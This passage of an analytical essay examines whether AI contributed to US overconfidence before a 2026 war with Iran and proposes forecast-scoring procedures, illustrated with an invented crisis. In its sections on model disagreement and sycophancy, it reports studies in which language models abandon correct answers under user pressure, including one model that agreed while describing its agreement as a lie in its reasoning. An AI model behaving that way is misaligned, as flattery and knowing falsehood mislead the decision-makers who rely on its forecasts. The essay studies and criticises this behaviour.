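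The best evidence of exaggerated hopes for AI comes from Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst. He writes that Air Force generals and others in the Pentagon have told him they hope AI will be a "magic solution" to the ineffectiveness of strategic bombing. He does not name them or say when they told him, and none of them is known to have advised Trump on Iran. Their hope contradicts US Air Force doctrine, cited by Schmitt, which warns that strategic attack is unlikely to achieve the desired outcomes by itself.

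### What AI might have advised

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, suggests that AI helped with operations but not with strategy (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). He argues that generative AI understands the world poorly, handles new situations badly and flatters its users. He can easily imagine some of the Pentagon's leaders succumbing to the flattery, but gives no evidence that any did. His first two claims are also too sweeping, because the best AI systems now forecast ordinary political events about as well as top human forecasters.

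One informal test suggests that advice from a language model might have discouraged the attack. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal describes asking Claude to write a memo to the president on the likely results of joining Israel's attack, using only material published by 26 February. After about four minutes, Claude predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and strike Gulf states. It put the chance of a rapid political collapse at 10 to 15 per cent, a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 per cent, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners at 35 to 45 per cent.

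The memo is less impressive than it looks because de Waal requested it after the war had started. He checked the dates of its sources, but later events could still have affected which sources Claude found or what was in its training data. He also asked specifically about killing the supreme leader and about the risks of retaliation, so the prompt contained part of the answer. The war became both a regional conflict and a stalemate, the two scenarios Claude rated most likely, so Claude had little room to be wrong.

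By contrast, the models that Li and colleagues tested tended at first to predict rapid containment. An official could probably have got either a gloomy or a fairly reassuring forecast by choosing the question. If officials did use AI for political advice in February, it matters a good deal who wrote the prompt and whether Trump's advisers saw every answer.

### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without any American deaths. The Irish Times account says the raid especially emboldened Trump, and RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* says it inflated his expectations of Iran. Trump still made the comparison in his post of 3 December, boasting that America had won in Venezuela "in one day" and then praising the blockade of Iran.

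The Caracas raid was good evidence of American commandos' skill but much weaker evidence of how Iran's leaders would respond to force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American forces had an 80 per cent chance of carrying out their plan against Iran, and that if they did, there was a 20 per cent chance that Iran's leaders would concede. The overall chance of success would be 16 per cent. A flawless raid in Caracas might justify raising the first figure to 95 per cent, which would bring the overall chance to 19 per cent. A president who also raised the second figure to 50 per cent because of the raid would put the overall chance at about 48 per cent.

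AI may also have contributed to overconfidence indirectly, through Maduro's capture. Defense One cites reports that Pentagon leaders planned the raid with AI tools, including Claude. If those tools helped the raid succeed, and its success made Trump more confident about Iran, then AI contributed to his confidence without making any forecast. But nobody has shown that the raid would have gone worse without AI. Trump also seems to have gained confidence in American forces in general, so a similar raid planned entirely by people would probably have emboldened him just as much.

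Iran's mild response to the American strikes of June 2025 also strengthened his impression that a new war would be short. Iran had not closed the strait then, which seemed to support Rubio's view that it never would. But those strikes had not threatened the government's survival, so Iran's response to them was weak evidence of what it would do in a war that did.

### Other explanations for the misjudgment

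Confidence in air power is much older than AI. The forecasts for Iran closely resemble earlier hopes for quick results in Iraq and Kosovo, so forecasters could have made the same mistake without AI. Stimson Center commentary on the 2026 war used the same history to predict that Iran would emerge "battered but not broken".

Israel's persuasion clearly mattered. Its prediction of a short war against a weak Iran had more influence than its promise of an uprising, which Trump's advisers rejected. Caine told Trump that the Israelis routinely oversold their plans. Israeli officials may also have misled themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they’ll be ‘slaughtered’* describes an American diplomatic cable from mid-March in which Israeli officials said they had expected more chaos after Khamenei's death but now judged that the regime was "not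 cracking".

Trump's own wishes made him receptive. Several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting, and according to the Irish Times, he often seemed to hear only what he wanted to hear. Three weeks into the war, Treverton wrote in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that the president had seemingly sidelined the intelligence agencies, but later accounts suggest that he listened to them and went ahead anyway.

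Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* calls this "permission capture", in which a president discounts good intelligence because he prefers advice that permits action. The idea explains why accurate forecasts did not help. But the article relies heavily on the officials' scorn for regime change, which Trump had said was not his concern. The same officials told him that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military were achievable. His neglect of the warnings about the strait is a better example of permission capture.

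Trump could also have gone to war knowing it was a gamble. Reuters reported in *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk* (The Citizen) that he heard in briefings that an attack could cause major American casualties but could also shift the region in America's favour. Netanyahu argued that waiting was riskier still, because it would give Iran time to speed up missile production and protect its nuclear programme. Everyone at the meeting also understood that Iran could build missiles and drones faster than the United States could build interceptors. A president who accepted this reasoning might attack despite poor odds without being overconfident. This probably explains part of the decision, but it fits badly with Trump's belief that Iran would yield before it could close the strait.

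These explanations can all be true at once. The public record best supports a combination of Trump's wishes, Israeli persuasion and confidence from recent military successes. There is the least direct evidence for AI's role, though AI may have strengthened the confidence in American forces. Most of the documents that could show whether it did are still secret.

The war cannot settle whether AI added to leaders' confidence, because nobody can observe the same decision made without AI. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that AI did or did not add to their confidence. The chance that leaders would forecast a quick victory and then face a stalemate might be 80 per cent if it did and 70 per cent if it did not, since leaders have often made such forecasts without AI. Seeing this happen should then raise the person's estimate of the probability that AI contributed from 50 per cent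 to only about 53 per cent.

Documents from before the war would be far more informative. If they showed that a simulation had given high odds of Iranian capitulation and that an adviser had repeated those odds to Trump before he approved the attack on 27 February, the case against AI would be much stronger. If they showed that the simulations had predicted that the strait would close and the government would survive, those predictions would count among the warnings that he set aside.

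## How AI could reduce overconfidence

AI could make leaders less overconfident about coercion if governments used it to criticize their own plans as well as to find targets. In minutes, a language model can search the record for past campaigns that resemble a new plan, including failures that the plan's sponsors would rather not mention. It can also argue the adversary's side, list fifty ways the plan could fail and give each one a probability that someone can check later. A former commander quoted in The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men* calls silence about a tough decision the true disrespect, but officers who need a superior's approval for promotion may still stay silent, whereas a model has no career to protect.

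Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two teachers at the US Army's staff college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a CIA method in which analysts list several explanations and compare every piece of evidence with all of them. Suppose an adversary asks for talks after a week of bombing. The request should barely change the forecast, because a government would ask for talks whether it was ready to concede or only stalling. Planners who expect a concession will see the request as confirmation unless they consider both explanations. The system would also require planners to replace words such as "likely" with numerical probabilities.

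Because AI has made it easy to produce many plans, an easy way to criticize them is especially valuable. A human red team, which plays the enemy to find a plan's weaknesses, could not examine each of a hundred machine-generated options, but a model could. But experiments show that models often give way to their users, so the two teachers go too far in calling such a partner "incorruptible".

### Do people forecast better with AI?

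*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an encouraging early experiment from November 2023, in which 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's price in roubles. People who used GPT-4-Turbo made errors 24 to 28 per cent smaller than those of people who used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. GPT-4-Turbo helped even when the researchers told it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). This biased version's forecast of migrant arrivals by sea was nearly six times the true figure, so its users presumably did not just copy it. But participants gave single figures instead of probabilities, so the experiment measured their accuracy and not their overconfidence.

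How people use AI may matter more than whether they have it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, scored 77 people's forecasts of real events that a prediction market was also forecasting.

| How people forecast | People | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopting the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
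| Using the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoning back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

People who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent. A leader who decides to bomb and then asks a model to check the plan would be using AI in a similar way. But this was a pilot study with nine people in that group, and Ming grouped people by how they had worked, so those nine may have been poor forecasters to begin with. The four models scored 0.055 on average without human help, so most people with AI would probably have done better to submit the AI's forecast unchanged.

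Ming also tested a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Nine of 30 people reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 in the main study. The difference could easily be due to chance. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10, and officials who disliked an AI critic that much would probably stop using it.

AI help can raise confidence along with accuracy. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants got 45.7 per cent of answers right before they read an AI analysis and 57.5 per cent afterwards. They became more confident in 35.9 per cent of cases and less confident in 5.1 per cent. These figures don't establish whether the extra confidence was justified. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared confidence with accuracy more directly. After talking to a language model, participants raised the probability they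 assigned to its answer from 53 to 81 per cent. The model was right 75 per cent of the time, so they went from trusting it too little to trusting it slightly too much.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment that improved people's calibration. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94 per cent of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities that understated the system's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the system's verdicts. Calibration error fell only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, by about a third. That group mainly learned to give less extreme answers, and did not become better than the others at distinguishing cells that showed signs of cancer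 from those that didn't.

A leader in a real crisis needs the most accurate number available, so a planning tool should not understate its confidence to teach caution. Teaching caution should conflict less with stating accurate odds in coercion, because honest forecasts of whether a government will yield should mostly be moderate. A system that is right 94 per cent of the time, by contrast, has to give extreme probabilities to be well calibrated.

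### Do models keep disagreeing?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stick to a correct answer when a mistaken user, played by a second model, keeps objecting for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false premise, four commercial models had endorsed the premise or failed to correct it in 25 to 51 per cent of cases within five turns, and in 65 to 97 per cent within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly denied that traffic lights detect cars by weight, then agreed with the user on the twelfth turn, although it described agreeing as a lie in its written reasoning.

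Newer models may keep their answers for more turns, and few officials would argue for 25. But these questions had known answers. Nobody can look up whether an adversary will concede, and an official can always claim to have information that the model lacks. Sometimes the official will be right, so a critic that never changed its forecast would also be useless.

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) argues that a military assistant that agrees too readily would worsen its users' biases and, over time, make the whole organisation trust it too much. Kwik thinks better design can never fully solve the problem, so he recommends training users as well. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorse a user's counterargument more often when it arrives as a reply than when they judge both arguments side by side. To reduce this effect, staff could save the model's first forecast,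 then give it and an official's objection to a fresh copy of the model without saying who wrote which.

An AI critic may also be better than an officer assigned to object. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue convincingly for views they do not hold, and an earlier study in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under certain conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), however, participants described the AI's effect on the group's decisions as subtle, although its objections made a junior participant feel less alone.

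### A forecast sheet for an invented crisis

Most of the useful procedures fit on one sheet that officials complete before a strike and cannot change afterwards. Suppose a country called Arden wants its neighbour Belmar to withdraw its artillery from a border valley. Arden's air force proposes ten nights of strikes on ammunition depots. On 1 May the staff fill in the first half of the sheet.

| Entry | What the staff write |
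|---|---|
| Concession sought | All of Belmar's heavy guns leave the valley |
| Deadline | 30 June |
| Who judges the result | An office that did not plan the strikes, using satellite images |
| How damage leads to the concession | The guns run short of shells, the generals tell Belmar's president that they cannot hold the valley, and the president withdraws to save the guns |
| Early signs | Shelling falls by half by 20 May, and Belmar's army asks for talks by 5 June |
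| Weakest evidence | One intercepted call, seven months old, suggesting that the president listens to the generals |
| Limit | No strikes after the tenth night without a new sheet |

To complete the fourth entry, the staff must explain why destroying depots would change the president's mind. The sixth entry shows the leader that a crucial step in that explanation depends on one old telephone call.

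The second half contains the forecasts. The staff, a panel of AI models and an analyst who opposes the plan each write theirs before seeing the others'.

| Event by 30 June | Staff | AI panel | Dissenting analyst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes disable at least 80% of the depots | 90% | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Belmar withdraws all the guns | 60% | 35% | 15% | No |
| Belmar attacks one of Arden's ports | 20% | 40% | 60% | Yes |
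| Belmar withdraws all the guns if Arden does not strike | 25% | 20% | 10% | Unknown |

The last row matters most for the decision. The staff estimate that the strikes will raise the chance of a withdrawal by 35 percentage points, compared with 15 in the AI panel's estimate and 5 in the analyst's. Once Arden has bombed, nobody can check these estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the strikes. But the row keeps the staff from crediting the strikes with a withdrawal they already thought fairly likely without them.

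On 1 July the separate office scores the sheet. For the withdrawal, the staff's Brier score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, the panel's is about 0.12 and the analyst's about 0.02. For the port attack, the scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. The early signs help locate the staff's mistake. Shelling fell by half on schedule, but Belmar's army never asked for talks. The bombing did cause a shortage of shells, so the staff were probably wrong about what the generals or the president would do next.

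The office has to report scores for targets and political effects separately. Suppose the staff had made 20 forecasts about targets, all at 90 per cent and all correct. Their average score across these and the two political forecasts would be about 0.05, which looks excellent. Their average for the political forecasts alone is 0.50, twice as bad as always answering 50 per cent.

### Different models, dated evidence and unedited dissent

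Arden's panel should contain different models instead of many copies of one. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and forecast again. Error fell by about 4 per cent when the models came from three developers and had the same information, but groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve.

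Models from different developers still make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. By the formula used earlier for simulation runs, three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. That estimate is probably somewhat too low, because surprising events make all forecasters err in the same direction even if they reason independently.

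All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Staff could partly correct for this by asking half the panel whether Belmar will withdraw and the other half whether it will keep its guns in place. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends averaging repeated runs and applying a statistical correction for such biases, but a correction based on ordinary questions might not work for forecasts about governments under attack.

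Software can also force people to look at the evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to search for schools, hospitals and homes near a target. The search always includes the no-strike list, but commanders choose the other data sets and the search radius. A planning tool could similarly hide its forecast until the user had opened the main evidence and seen its date. This would work only if the date showed when someone last checked the facts rather than when they last saved the file.

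The analyst's dissent should reach Arden's leader in the analyst's own words. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI system raised its own objections, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, juniors could privately send objections to the system, which rewrote them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The experiment does not show that unedited dissent improves decisions. But a rewritten objection could lose the detail that makes it convincing, and a leader who thinks a machine wrote it cannot question the person who knows the evidence.

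### What armed forces have adopted

In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. Officials must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and a new monthly board can waive requirements not set by law. Officials must also measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the public text does not require anyone to score forecasts of what an adversary will do.

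Parts of the strategy could still support such a rule. Project Grant, for example, is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Results are easiest to interpret when someone has written down beforehand what they expect. The strategy also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. The main concern there is ideological bias, but the same benchmarks could test whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back.

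American rules on human judgment mostly concern weapons. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons such as missiles that choose their own targets to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an official Department of War summary, the weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to require such testing for software that only predicts an adversary's response, even if a president orders a large missile attack because of its forecast.

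Allied guidance has gaps too. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* notes that NATO members can use a "red card" to refuse a strike that breaks their national rules, but that NATO's standards do not explain how this would work when software cuts the time for review to seconds. Smaller forces are also building AI assistants. The Asser Institute's note on *Digital Yes-Men* mentions DefGPT, which the Dutch army is developing.

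The RUSI commentary also contrasts the scripted raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 with the faster campaign of 2026. It recommends a fixed checkpoint before any strike, open to later inspection, at which someone confirms that the data are current. This could prevent some errors like the one at Minab, but it would do little about overconfidence in coercion. Planners had confirmed the targets of the 2025 raid in advance, and inspectors still lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

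In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The same is probably true of features that record and score forecasts.

### How these procedures could fail

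A leader can ignore a good forecast, as Trump did with the warnings about the Strait of Hormuz. A forecast sheet would have required him or his staff to write down a different probability and a reason for it, though it would not have stopped him from ignoring the warnings. Leaders may resist this because a leaked sheet could ruin them. A president who orders a strike after putting its chance of success at 30 per cent will find it hard to explain the deaths if it fails, and an adversary that learns of the figure may decide to hold out. Governments would probably have to keep the sheets secret for years, which would make it easier to cheat.

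Officials can also pick whichever model gives the forecast they want. If five models put the chance of a concession at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60 per cent, a staff that wants to attack can report only the 60 per cent estimate. To prevent this, the office that scores the forecasts could choose the models and write the questions, then send the leader every answer.

The small number of relevant cases is the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose a system always gives coercive campaigns a 60 per cent chance of success and the true rate is 35 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about two dozen forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. Horowitz and Reiter found only 53 attempts at coercion by all countries in most of a century. Meanwhile, a leader may trust the system because of its record on easier questions.

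The American strategy adds another difficulty by calling for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Each model would be replaced long before anyone had scored it on two dozen campaigns, and its replacement would start without a record.
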